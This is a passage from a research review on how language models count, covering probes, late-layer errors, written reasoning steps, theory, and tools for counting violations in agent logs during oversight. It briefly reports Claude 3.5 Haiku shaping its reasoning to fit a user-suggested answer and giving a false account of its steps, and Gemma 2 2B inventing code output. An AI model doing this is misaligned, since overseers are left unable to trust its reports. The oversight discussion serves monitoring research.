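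Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found the curve in the fifth layer of Llama 3.1 8B and removed the three dimensions that contain it. The model's line-breaking errors rose sharply, whereas removing three random dimensions had no effect.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* that Llama 3.1 70B uses a similar comparison for other tasks. They asked it for sentences of a given length that end in a given word, such as ten words ending in "telescope". Three heads in one layer responded more strongly as the end of the sentence approached. The same heads do this when the model has to infer the length, for instance from earlier strings in the prompt. When they replaced the internal states at the ends of two strings with states from shorter strings, the model predicted that the next string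 would also be short.

These tasks rarely need an exact count. A line that ends one word early still looks normal, and Llama's sentences were often a few words off when the target was above 11 words. But when someone asks how many items are in a list, an answer that is off by one is wrong.

### Seven models and 1,300 lists

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (September 2026), Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven open models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked for the number of items as a single integer. Some lists contained common English words, and others contained rare words, foreign words or random strings.

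The models failed in different ways, but their failures should have been similar if a shared bottleneck caused them. With lists of common words, Qwen 2.5 32B was right about all 20 that had 10 items but only one of the 20 that had 11, which it usually counted as 12. It was right about 15 of the 20 that had 12, so when it answered 12 for one of these lists, the list was more likely to have 11 items than 12.

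Gemma 2 27B also tended to give even numbers for odd counts, although the smaller Gemma 2 9B did not. When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong, its answer was nearly always too low, and OLMo 2 32B favoured a few numbers such as 8, 9 and 11. All seven models did better on random strings than on common words, even though the random strings had about four times as many tokens. Tokenization is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the errors.

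Ait Hou and colleagues then trained a linear probe on each model's last layer, at the position just before the answer. They used 520 lists of common words and tested each probe on lists that it had not seen in training:

| Model | Model correct | Probe correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 96% |
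| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39% | 90% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 95% |

Probes trained on shuffled labels were right only about 7 percent of the time. The researchers also trained probes to read the answers the models gave. When a model was wrong, these probes found its answer in only 40 to 76 percent of cases, although the model computes its answer from the same vector. The model's output step evidently does not always respond to the information that a linear probe reads most easily.

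The wrong answer appears late in the network. Ait Hou and colleagues applied each model's output step to earlier layers of Qwen 14B, Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B, using lists of 11, 13 and 15 items that the models had miscounted. The middle layers favoured the correct last digit, and the wrong digit overtook it only towards the end.

The researchers tried to undo this late change by multiplying the output of one late feed-forward block by −0.5. On errors they had not used to choose the block, this corrected 20 percent for Qwen 32B and 25 percent for Qwen 14B, but only 5.5 percent for Gemma 27B. Two models can evidently make the same kind of mistake for different internal reasons. An earlier trial on eight errors per model had suggested that the intervention would fix most errors in both families. It is not usable even for Qwen, because in a wider test it fixed 84 answers and broke 182.

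### Repeated words, letters and digits

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models to count ten copies of "apple". Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. Two larger Qwen models answered correctly. Putting commas between the words corrected the answers of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but not Llama 3.2 1B.

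Probes could read the count in all five models. In the three that failed, Venkatesh traced the wrong answer to a feed-forward block 85 to 93 percent of the way through the network, and removing the block changed the answer. Venkatesh concludes that the block overwrites a correct count. This fits the 3B Llama model best, where the leading number changed from the correct 10 just before the block to 14 just after it. In the 1B model, it changed from 12 to 8, both wrong.

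*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for letters. The researchers asked 12 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than guessing. Probes recovered letter counts from the early and middle layers, but a few components in the last layers lowered the probability of the correct answer.

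Datta and colleagues found those components by copying internal states from one prompt into another, using only prompts where the model already preferred the right answer to its main competitors. The test therefore shows which components work against a correct answer, but it is less direct evidence about what happens when the model answers incorrectly.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) explains this geometrically. A model scores each output token by taking the dot product of its final vector with that token's row of weights. If a larger count moves the vector perpendicular to the digits' rows, the digits' scores do not change. Garcia had models count the animals of one kind in a passage and measured the angle between the count direction and the digits' rows. In Qwen3-8B, the cosine of that angle never exceeded 0.032, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction.

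However, a cosine this small is weak evidence of a fault. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of about 0.013 with any given row. Later layers can also convert a count into a form that aligns with the output rows, so its direction in an early layer doesn't have to align with them.

Garcia's attempts at repair support this objection:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Correct when limited to the digits 1–9 | Correct in free text |
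|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Retrained output rows for nine digits | 60.7% | 0% |
| Small changes to the attention weights | 96.0% | 83.1% |

Changing the attention weights worked much better than changing the output rows. After the attention change, the count direction in an early layer was still as close to perpendicular to the digit rows as before, so misalignment in that layer cannot be what prevented the original model from answering. The change helped the count reach the last layer in a usable form. In that layer, the correct digit rose from a median rank of about 55,000 among all possible tokens to first place.

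### Short lists and long lists

Dai and Fan's result for Gemma 3 seems to contradict these studies, because the readable count went wrong at the same length as the answers. But the experiments covered different ranges:

| Study | What the models counted | Readable count when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | 1 to 3 letters | present in early and middle layers |
| Garcia | 1 to 12 animals in a passage | present |
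| Venkatesh | 3 to 15 repeated words | present |
| Ait Hou and colleagues | 3 to 15 different items | correct in 85 to 96 percent of errors |
| Dai and Fan, Gemma 3 27B | identical items, with errors from 27 | wrong from about the same length |
| Dai and Fan, six other models | identical items, past each model's capacity | weak in early layers, reversed in the last |

The results fit together if models fail in two ways. On short lists, the count is available but the model does not turn it into the right answer, while on long lists the count itself becomes unreliable. Some models may fail in both ways. Dai and Fan tested six models on lists that mixed the counted item with others, at counts well within the models' capacity. In three of the models, a linear readout gave the exact count more often than the model's own answer did.

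The apparent loss of the count on long lists may be partly an artefact of the probes. For the six models, Dai and Fan fitted a probe to lists that each model could count and then applied it to longer ones. Ait Hou and colleagues similarly trained a probe on Qwen 32B's internal states for lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. It predicted about 10 for every length and was never right. A probe trained on the full range was right on about 75 to 93 percent of the lists at each of those longer lengths, so the count was still readable. A straight direction fitted to one part of a curve can fail this way where the curve bends.

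Another of Dai and Fan's experiments gives some independent support for a real loss. They shifted the internal count at every item in the list, starting from the middle layers. In three of the six models, this changed the answer when the list was within the model's capacity but had almost no effect on longer lists. In the other three, the shift did not change the answer at either length, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

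### What a probe can establish

A probe can recover the count from a model's internal state even if the model doesn't use the count in that form. When Dai and Fan changed the readable count at the last position before the answer, the answer almost always stayed the same. The vector at that position did matter as a whole, because replacing all of it with one from another list carried over the start of that list's answer.

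Todd and colleagues found a similar gap in line breaking. Llama 3.1 8B missed the correct line width by 13.5 characters on average. When they trained it to bring its internal counts closer to a perfect helix, without training it on the correct line breaks, the average error fell to 7.3. But when they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error was still 12.9, so the training must also have changed something outside the helix. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced the error further, to 4.6, while making the helix only slightly more regular.

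A readable count also does not guarantee good performance. In T-Tech's tests, the character count was about equally readable in two small models, Pythia-160m (R² of 0.74) and Pythia-410m (0.72), but the smaller model predicted only 36 percent of the line breaks, while the larger one predicted 64 percent.

Probes can also pick up a quantity that correlates with the count. In the example lists of common words that Ait Hou and colleagues print, every item is a single token. The rest of the prompt never changed, so each extra item made the input one token longer. A probe could score well by reading input length, which a model may track for other reasons. Venkatesh's repeated words have the same problem, and each of those probes was trained on only 13 prompts.

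This objection does not apply to all the studies. Garcia varied passage length independently of the number of animals. In Dai and Fan's mixed lists, the count and the total length could be read along nearly perpendicular directions. Models can therefore represent a count separately from length. Still, the figures of 85 to 96 percent may overstate how often the seven models had counted the items.

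A wrong total is weak evidence about what an AI system read. If an agent reports 12 tests and its log contains 11, it may still have processed every entry correctly, and the error alone does not show that it skipped one or lied. An overseer can learn more by asking the agent to list the items. When Ait Hou and colleagues had Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo 32B write out each list before giving the total, accuracy rose to between 97 and 100 percent.

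A second model's agreement may add little if the two models are related. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which its developers built from a Qwen model, also tended to give even numbers for odd counts, although it reasons before answering.

An overseer could in principle use a probe to detect when the internal count and the answer disagree. But this requires access to the model's internal state, a separate fit for each model, and training lists that cover the full range of counts the probe will be used on. Outside that range the probe can fail without any visible sign, as when the one trained on lists of at most 10 items gave 10 for a list of 15. Training also requires lists with known totals, and a program that can supply those totals can usually count the real list as well.

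## Counting with written steps

Ait Hou and colleagues tested three open models that often miscounted short lists. When told to write out the list first, the models counted correctly 97 to 100 percent of the time. Copying the items gave the models no new information, since the items were already in the prompt, but it reduced the computation needed in each pass through the network.

### What each pass has to do

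Suppose a model has to count the words in "oak, elm, oak, ash" and writes "1 oak, 2 elm, 3 oak, 4 ash, total 4". If we ignore the commas and treat every word and number as one token, this takes ten passes, which do four different jobs:

| Token to write | What the pass has to do |
|---|---|
| The next number, such as 3 | Find the last number written and add one |
| The next item, such as "elm" | Find the last copied item in the original list and copy the one after it |
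| "total" | Recognize that the list has no more items |
| The final 4 | Copy the last number written |

A model that answers at once has to combine the whole list into one vector and then tell neighbouring counts apart, which gets harder as the counts grow. If it writes a running tally instead, each pass only has to add one to the last number, such as turning "57" into "58", whether the list has 60 items or 6,000.

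Writing also lets the network build on its own results. Each layer reads only what the layer below it produced, so if a running count first appears in the last layer, later positions cannot use it. Once the model has written the count as a token, the count enters the next pass at the first layer, and every layer can use it. Small errors also do not build up from one pass to the next, because the model writes exactly 57 even if the vector behind "57" is slightly off.

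The hardest part is finding the right place in the original list. In the example, "oak" occurs twice, so a model that looks for the item after "oak" finds both "elm" and "ash". It also has to use the item before "oak", or track its position in some other way.

### What steps add in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal, who proved that a single pass stays within TC0, studied written steps in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). A transformer can compute more with more steps. As Ahvonen and colleagues summarize the result, if the number of steps can grow polynomially with the input length, transformers solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on steps, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape.

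To imitate a Turing machine, the transformer writes down what the machine does at each step. It then finds the head's current position by adding up all the moves so far, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain. The general method therefore depends on an exact count itself. Attention provides only an average, the position divided by the number of steps *t*. Merrill and Sabharwal recover the position with layer normalization. For a given position, the pair (position/*t*, 1/*t*) points in the same direction for every *t*, so after normalization it depends only on the position.

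Counting does not need this extra power, because it already lies within TC0. Written steps help in more practical ways, such as reducing how much information each pass has to collect. Schnabel and colleagues study this with BAPO, their model of limited communication between the earlier and later parts of an input. In this model, finding the majority in a single pass requires a summary that grows with the length of the list. They proved that with written steps, a two-bit summary and three tokens of attention are enough for any problem a computer can solve, up to any chosen input length. Their construction writes out the machine's entire tape again at every step, so the text can become impractically long.

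Tomlinson and colleagues later found a flaw in BAPO's definition that makes the theorem less surprising. Under the definition, every question about a list becomes easy if the list appears twice, and a model that can write could make the second copy itself. Schnabel and colleagues' construction does not use this flaw, but the definition alone is not enough to show that the many small steps are necessary.

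### How many steps a count needs

Other theorems set a minimum number of steps. Bavandpour and colleagues (2025) proved such bounds for hard attention, in which each head attends to a single position. Hahn's argument about parity suggests that the number of passes in such a model must grow with the length of the string, because one pass can depend on only a constant number of bits, while parity depends on all of them. Tomlinson and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of steps needed to compute majority in BAPO must grow in proportion to the length of the input.

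These minimums do not apply directly to real models, because softmax attention averages over every position at once and a single head can decide majority without any written steps. But models do write more for longer lists. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven open models a series of 20 to 60 letters, one per turn, and asked which of two letters had occurred more often. In every model, the reasoning got markedly longer with more letters. It got only slightly shorter when one letter had a clearer lead. The models seem to go through the letters again even when the decision is easy.

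### Steps that work on longer lists

A model may write correct tallies for lists of the lengths it was trained on and still fail on longer ones. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on which kinds of steps extend to longer inputs. They studied programs that can write intermediate tokens in C-RASP, the small programming language built around counting. If the set of possible tokens is fixed, these programs still solve only tasks within TC0, the class that also limits a single pass. For any task outside TC0, an idealized learner keeps failing on some longer inputs, however long its training inputs become.

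The theorem does not rule out counting or parity, which lie inside TC0. Success on these tasks depends on the format of the steps. For the string 1101, Kraus and colleagues' parity program writes "E O E O", alternating between E for even and O for odd. It stops after writing one more token than the string has ones, and the last token is the answer. Each pass only has to look at the last token and compare two counts.

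Kraus and colleagues trained small transformers with 25 million parameters on strings of up to 30 bits. With this format the networks stayed accurate up to 60 bits, but with an ordinary format they failed on the longer strings. The researchers reported only the best three runs for each format, chosen partly by their results on longer inputs, so a typical run would probably do worse.

Even this format leaves some counting to the single pass. The network has to detect when 31 written tokens outnumber 30 ones, and their shares of the text differ by one divided by the text's length. This gap is larger than the one between neighbouring counts read from an attention weight, which shrinks with the square of the count, but at some length it also becomes too small for the number format.

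To get past TC0, Kraus and colleagues give each position in the input its own marker, called a signpost, and have the model record each change of value. With an unlimited supply of markers, the steps can simulate any Turing machine on inputs of any length. A real vocabulary is finite, but a model that reads at most *N* tokens needs only about *N*/2 markers. They also tried ordinary numbers as markers in prompts for three language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The markers generally improved accuracy at evaluating logical formulas and tracking rearranged objects, especially on longer problems. When the task is to count a whole list, numbering the items in the prompt already gives the answer.

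*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that ordinary training can produce steps that extend to longer inputs. This seems to contradict the barrier, but Kraus and colleagues point out that the proof also needs a growing set of identifiers for the steps. In both results, labeling each place helps. The 2025 paper describes the experimental evidence on longer inputs as mixed.

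### Limits on copying

A numbered list is useful only if the model copies the items correctly. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, gives two limits on such copying. The argument starts with a model that always picks the most likely token. Such a model gives only one output for each prompt, so it cannot produce more different outputs than there are prompts it can tell apart.

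Suppose a prompt consists of *m* vectors with *d* numbers each, and the network can distinguish *K* values of each number. It can then produce at most *K*^(*dm*) outputs. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, there are *V*ⁿ sequences of length *n*, so the network cannot produce all of them once

*n* > *m* · *d* · ln *K* / ln *V*

For 4,096 dimensions, 256 values per dimension and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the limit is about 1,900 output tokens for each prompt vector. Beyond that length, each additional token multiplies the number of possible sequences by 128,000 but does not raise the maximum number of outputs, so the maximum share of sequences that the model can produce falls by the same factor.

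Meyer and colleagues tested this by keeping a model's weights fixed and searching for one to five prompt vectors that made it reproduce a given text exactly. The search nearly always succeeded up to a certain text length, then soon began to fail. That length rose almost linearly with the number of vectors. Their most refined estimate of the limit was 5 to 11 times higher than the measured one, which is fairly close for a bound that uses only the geometry of the vectors.

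This limit does not explain why models fail at copying. A prompt that contains the list is at least as long as the copy, so a limit that allows many output tokens per prompt vector does not rule out copying. For copying, Meyer and colleagues rely on another theorem, which covers prompts of any length and assumes that the network cannot distinguish prompts whose vectors have nearly the same distribution. But with 4,096 dimensions, that theorem's threshold is a number with more than a thousand digits, even if the network can distinguish only two values of each number in a vector.

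The researchers also fine-tuned pretrained models to copy random strings of up to 50 symbols. The models copied short strings almost perfectly but failed abruptly beyond a length that varied by model. The theorem predicts an abrupt failure, but only at lengths far beyond any real input. More likely, the models did not learn a way of copying that works on strings longer than those in training. The best guide to how well a deployed model copies is a direct test, such as the one in which Claude Sonnet 5 copied up to 448 identical items.

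### Where written steps help

GPT-5 counts better with written steps. In tests by Altabaa and colleagues, it failed both majority and parity at 128 bits with reasoning off, as did the four other models. With medium reasoning effort, it solved most of the tasks, including these two, at every size up to 128. Passing the parity test required at least 95 percent correct answers, and estimating doesn't help because a count that is off by one gives the wrong parity. GPT-5 must therefore have tracked the exact number of ones, or at least whether it was odd or even, nearly every time.

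GPT-5 still failed at adding binary numbers, matching brackets and deciding whether three given positions all contained a 1. The bracket task required a long list of legal next tokens, which probably explains that failure. On the addition task, GPT-5 ran out of tokens on 3 to 25 percent of problems, depending on how the researchers arranged the digits. Excluding those answers would have raised its accuracy at some sizes, but it would still have failed the task.

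Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, measured the effect of reasoning in 12 pairs of open models. Most pairs were a single model run with reasoning off and on. The models had to count 1 to 20 short records scattered through a passage of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Without reasoning, median accuracy in the shortest passages was 100 percent for 3 records, 30 percent for 10 and 0 percent for 20. Reasoning raised average accuracy over all lengths and counts by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

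Reasoning helped less in long passages. Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google, counted five records correctly 37 percent of the time in passages of 1,000 tokens without reasoning and 100 percent of the time with it. At 20,000 tokens, the figures were 33 and 43 percent. Shan and colleagues suggest that each step has some chance γ of missing a record, and that this chance rises with the length of the passage. If the errors are independent, a count of *N* records is right with probability (1 − γ)ᴺ:

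| Chance of an error per step | 20 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

By this formula, a model can make only about one error in 50,000 steps if it is to count 500 items correctly 99 percent of the time. Real errors may partly cancel out, since missing one item and counting another twice leaves the total unchanged. A model can also correct some errors by rechecking its work.

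Without reasoning, certain attention heads in the models spread their attention over all the records at once, just before the model answered. With reasoning, heads focused on the next record each time the model was about to list one. Shan and colleagues tried to tell from Qwen3-8B's internal state which of ten records it had reached. They succeeded 98 percent of the time at the items in its written list, but only 46 percent of the time at the records in the passage when it answered without reasoning.

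The written lists in that comparison were numbered, so the internal state may partly reflect the number the model had just written. But Shan and colleagues also found signs of an internal count when the models listed records without numbering them. Changes to the internal states suggested that the models update this count as they go and use it for the total.

Xue and colleagues studied how models use written counts to reach an answer. When the models answered directly, the last few letters influenced the answer far more than the rest, and the answers were little better than guesses. When the models reasoned first, every letter had nearly the same influence. Yet just before the answer, the models' attention to the original letters was still concentrated on the beginning and end of the sequence. In the examples the researchers examined in detail, the models went through the letters and wrote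 down counts as they reasoned, then based their answers partly on those counts.

Xue and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates a count the model did not have before. Probes have found readable counts in models that answered wrongly, but on shorter lists, mostly of 3 to 15 items. The attention patterns alone also do not prove that the written counts caused the answer. Over ten practice rounds without reasoning, the models' direct answers got worse and more confident, even though the models were told after each round whether they had been right.

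A model can also write less by splitting the list into groups. Given 48 items in six groups of eight, it can count each group in a single pass, write six numbers instead of 48, and add them. Each group is short enough to count fairly reliably. Hasani and colleagues (2026), whose work Shan and colleagues cite, found that models counted better when they added up partial counts this way. However, a wrong partial count does not show which item the model missed.

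### Where written steps fail

Some models count badly even when they can write out their steps. Yehudai and colleagues let Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024, reason step by step while counting how often a number occurred in a list. Its errors still rose steeply as the lists got longer. On longer lists, it often wrote a short Python program and then made up the output, because it couldn't run code. In one case it reported 10 when the right answer was 11.

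When the model did go through a list of 20 numbers one by one to count the 2s, it answered 7 instead of 6. Yehudai and colleagues attribute the error to an extra 2 in the model's written steps. Those steps also leave out several other numbers, so a reader who compared them with the list would soon notice that something was wrong.

Identical symbols are harder to count. For the models Dai and Fan tested, the median gain from reasoning was zero. Many did not write a real tally, and even a careful tally is difficult because nothing in a row of *a*'s shows which ones the model has already counted. The records in Shan and colleagues' passages were distinct, so a model could find the next one by looking for what came after the last one it had counted.

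To count reliably in writing, a model has to record its progress as it goes, write enough steps to cover the list, and return to the right place after each one, so more text alone is not enough. GPT-5 evidently did all of this with 128 bits, even though a string of bits contains only two symbols and many repeated stretches. Gemma 2 wrote steps but lost its place after a few items. Training may explain much of the difference, since developers train reasoning models specifically to solve problems in writing.

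### When a written count can be trusted

A reader can easily check a numbered list by comparing each line with the original, making sure that no item is missing or repeated, and seeing whether the total matches the last number. If everything agrees, the total is right, whether or not the model used the list to reach it. This makes a numbered list more useful than an explanation of a decision, which can be plausible but false, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's statement that it had "carried the 1".

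Not every written count allows this check. The "E O E O" format works well on longer strings, but the text does not show which 1s the network counted, so a reader has to count them independently to check it. A reader can check partial counts group by group, but has to recount within each group.

It is harder to tell whether the model used its steps. One argument is that if a model cannot do a task in a single pass but does it reliably in writing, the written text must be part of the computation. GPT-5's results on parity support this, because it failed without reasoning and passed with it. But the argument depends on what a particular model can do in one pass. No theorem shows that counting at the lengths people use requires more than a single pass, so a better model may not need the steps. The text may also leave out part of the computation, as when a model keeps an internal count while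 writing an unnumbered list.

A first guess could also influence the written steps. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, studied this partly with questions about how often a letter occurs in a word. They made three reasoning models answer each question 64 times without reasoning and once with it:

| Model | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Extra length when guesses were far off |
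|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.8% | 99.2% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 92.6% | 21% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 17.3% | 73.3% | 30% |

The last column compares the half of the questions where the guesses were furthest from the reasoned answer with the other half. The models reached their first answer after about the same amount of text in both halves, so the questions were probably about equally difficult. The extra text came afterwards, when the models rechecked an answer that conflicted with their guess.

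Two experiments support the view that the guess causes this rechecking. In letter-counting tasks, Dang and colleagues deleted the question as soon as R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had reached an answer. The model then wrote about a third less text after that point, and its accuracy barely changed. Training the model to make wrong first guesses increased rechecking, and training it to make right ones reduced it.

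In these tests, first guesses mainly wasted effort. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning corrected its most common guess on at least 43% of questions, or about 98% of those where that guess was wrong. In extreme cases, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B repeated the same text until it ran out of room and never answered. But letter counts are small, and these models can work them out in writing. By contrast, when Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find a cosine it could not calculate, it adjusted its steps to fit the answer a user had suggested. A first guess is probably more dangerous when the list is too long for the model to count even with written steps.

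Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out steps. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. As it grows, fewer tasks will require a model to write out its work, and a correct answer will be weaker evidence that the model used the steps it wrote. Counting may change more slowly than other tasks, since several leading models in 2026 lost count of identical items earlier than their predecessors did.

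A checked tally is still good evidence for the total in either case, but only if the reader can see it. Some providers show a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, and a summary may leave out the lines that contain a mistake. Asking for the numbered items in the answer itself is safer, each with a line number or another detail that locates it in the original. These details give the model the kind of markers that helped in Kraus and colleagues' experiments, and they let a reader or a simple program find skipped and repeated items.

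## Oversight tasks that need an exact count

People who oversee an AI agent may need to know how many of its actions broke a rule, whether its report leaves anything out, or how much money it has spent. Each of these tasks involves one of the computations described so far. If the agent's log records the relevant facts in a fixed form, a short program can do the computation exactly. But if a model first has to judge which entries break a rule, the total can be wrong even when the counting is perfect.

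### The computation in each task

| Oversight task | Computation | Likely error | Are written steps enough? | What a tool does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the flagged actions in a log | Query count | Off by a few, or a round guess if the log is long | For short logs, if the model numbers each flagged entry | Filters the entries and counts them |
| Check that a report covers every item | Comparing multisets | Overlooks a missing or repeated item | For short lists with identifiers | Matches identifiers and lists the differences |
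| Name the most common failure | Most frequent element | Picks the wrong one when two are close | If there are few categories | Tallies every category and sorts them |
| Tell whether a permission is on after many switches | Parity | One missed switch reverses the answer | If the model writes down the state after every switch | Replays the switches in order |
| Track spending | Running addition | Skips a payment or gets a digit wrong | For short ledgers, with a running balance | Adds the amounts and finds when they passed the limit |
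| Add up a rubric | Short addition | Misapplies a weight | Usually | Multiplies and adds |

Matching totals do not prove that a report is complete. Suppose a log contains tests 1 to 40, and the agent's report also lists 40 tests but includes test 12 twice and omits test 31. Comparing totals would miss both mistakes, but a program that compares test identifiers would find them.

If the log records only that someone switched the permission, the permission task involves parity, because the answer depends on whether the number of switches is odd or even. Developers can remove the counting by logging the permission's new state at each switch. The model then only has to look up the last such entry, which is much easier for a language model than counting.

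Checking only the final total may not be enough to monitor spending. An agent with a budget of $100 might spend $80, then $40, and then get a refund of $30. It ends at $90, within its budget, but it had reached $120 along the way. To notice this, a model has to get every intermediate total right.

A rubric usually has only a handful of scores, which current models can add without trouble. Most of the risk is that the individual scores are wrong.

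### Running code and splitting documents

Giving a model a code interpreter solves these tasks only if a program can identify the items to count. A program can count entries with the status "failed", but it cannot determine from a keyword search whether a customer's message is a complaint. The questions in OOLONG, the benchmark of totals from long documents, are like the complaint example because the documents do not include the category labels.

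Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool, a code interpreter and up to five steps to answer questions about the game transcripts in OOLONG. This agent scored 16 points lower than GPT-5 without tools on one episode and 18 points lower on two. The search tool returned single utterances, so the agent probably never saw much of what it had to count.

A better method lets a program pass pieces of the document to a model. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the whole document as a variable in a Python session. The main model at first sees only facts such as the document's length and its opening lines. It then writes code that cuts the document into pieces, calls a model on each piece and stores the answers in other variables. The main model never has to retype the document, which avoids the copying errors that Dai and Fan found in long repetitive lists.

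The table compares this method with others on OOLONG. Scores are out of 100, and the three tests used different questions, so only scores from the same test are comparable.

| Test | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, 131,000 tokens | GPT-5 reads the whole document | 44 |
| | GPT-5 with code only | 36 |
| | GPT-5 with code and calls to other models | 56–58 |
| 199 questions, 1,000 to 4 million tokens | GPT-5 reads the whole document | 59 |
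| | GPT-5 as a recursive language model | 64 |
| | GPT-5 as a coding agent | 72 |
| | GPT-5 directing other agents | 81 |
| 30 questions, 320,000 tokens | GPT-5.4 reads the whole document | 48 |
| | Small model trained to split documents | 47 |

In the first test, code helped GPT-5 only when it could call other models. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab observed that these calls let a model classify the text line by line instead of having to rely on keywords. The test had 50 questions, so a difference of 12 points could be partly due to chance.

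The gain was much larger on questions about pairs of entries. A list of 1,000 entries has about 500,000 pairs, too many for a model to go through in writing, but a program can loop over them easily. GPT-5 scored 0.1 on these questions when it read the document directly, 44 with code alone, and 58 to 76 with calls to other models.

Letting the called models make further calls helped GPT-5 but not the open model Qwen3-Coder, which scored 48 with one level of calls and 26 with two. The researchers attribute the drop to syntax errors in its code, which spread to the models it called. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and also found that deeper recursion could lead to redundant calls, badly formatted answers and much higher costs.

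Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, went further and gave each piece of the document to a full agent that could read files and run code. A parent agent writes a script that starts these agents in parallel and combines their results. This system scored 81 with GPT-5 in the second test and 90 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison with GPT-5 reading the whole document is uneven because about four of the 13 document lengths do not fit into GPT-5's context window, so the gain over the coding agent is better evidence for the method.

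The system was still unreliable at producing exact numbers. With GPT-5 it scored 87 to 89 on questions about labels, users and comparisons, but only 69 on questions with a numerical answer. Near misses on numerical questions earned partial credit, so at most 69 percent of those answers can have been exactly right. Lumer and colleagues attribute the lower score partly to near misses getting only partial credit, but this rule is more generous than the one for other questions, where a wrong answer gets nothing. The most likely reason for the gap is that a few misclassified entries almost always change a count but usually leave the most common category unchanged.

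### A small model trained to split documents

In the last test in the table, from October 2026, Sandlund trained a small Qwen model to use two tools, one that reads a stretch of the document and one that starts a fresh copy of the model with a new task. Each copy could hold only 8,000 tokens, compared with a million for GPT-5.4.

To count something, a copy divides its part of the document among further copies until each piece is short enough to read. The copies at the lowest level count their pieces and pass the subtotals back up. For tasks where order matters, each copy reads one piece, updates a running record and hands the rest of the document to the next copy. A split can cut an entry in two, so each copy handles the entries that begin in its piece and reads on until the last one is complete. This way, no entry is missed or counted twice.

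The trained model scored 61 at 10,000 tokens and GPT-5.4 scored 72, but the two were about level at 80,000 and 320,000. At 160,000 tokens GPT-5.4 was 9 points ahead, which is within the margin of error for 30 questions. On the counting questions alone, the trained model's score fell only from 45 at the shortest length to 40 at the longest. Splitting the document apparently kept accuracy from falling with length, but it did not make the counts exact. Sandlund attributes the remaining errors to misclassified entries and mistakes in merging the subtotals. The copies had no calculator or code interpreter, so a program could have prevented at least the addition mistakes.

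Models without this training used the same tools poorly. GPT-5.4 sometimes tried to read the whole document at once or passed the original question on unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 did somewhat better, but its counts were too high, and it started so many copies of itself that a 100-question test cost more than $300. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) also trains agents to delegate, because a single agent that cannot fit a long log into its context must search for patterns or read only selected parts.

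### A log of 2,000 entries

Even perfect addition cannot correct mistakes in deciding what to count. Imagine a log of 2,000 entries, of which 40 are violations. A model reads every entry separately. It catches 95 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other entries. A program then counts the flags:

| | Entries | Flags, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 40 | 38 |
| Other entries | 1,960 | 19.6 |
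| All | 2,000 | 57.6 |

The program reports about 58 violations when there are 40. It counts the flags correctly, but a third of them are false alarms because the 1 percent false-alarm rate applies to nearly 50 times as many entries as the detection rate does.

With these error rates, the total is too high when violations make up less than one sixth of the log and too low when they make up more. At exactly one sixth, false alarms and missed violations cancel out on average, so the total is about right even though many individual judgements are wrong.

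If the error rates are known, a simple formula can correct the total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a method that statisticians developed in 1978 for imperfect tests:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of violations that the model flags, here 0.95. Specificity is the share of other entries that it leaves unflagged, here 0.99. The flagged share is 57.6/2,000, or 0.0288, so the formula gives 0.0188/0.94 = 0.02, or 40 of the 2,000 entries.

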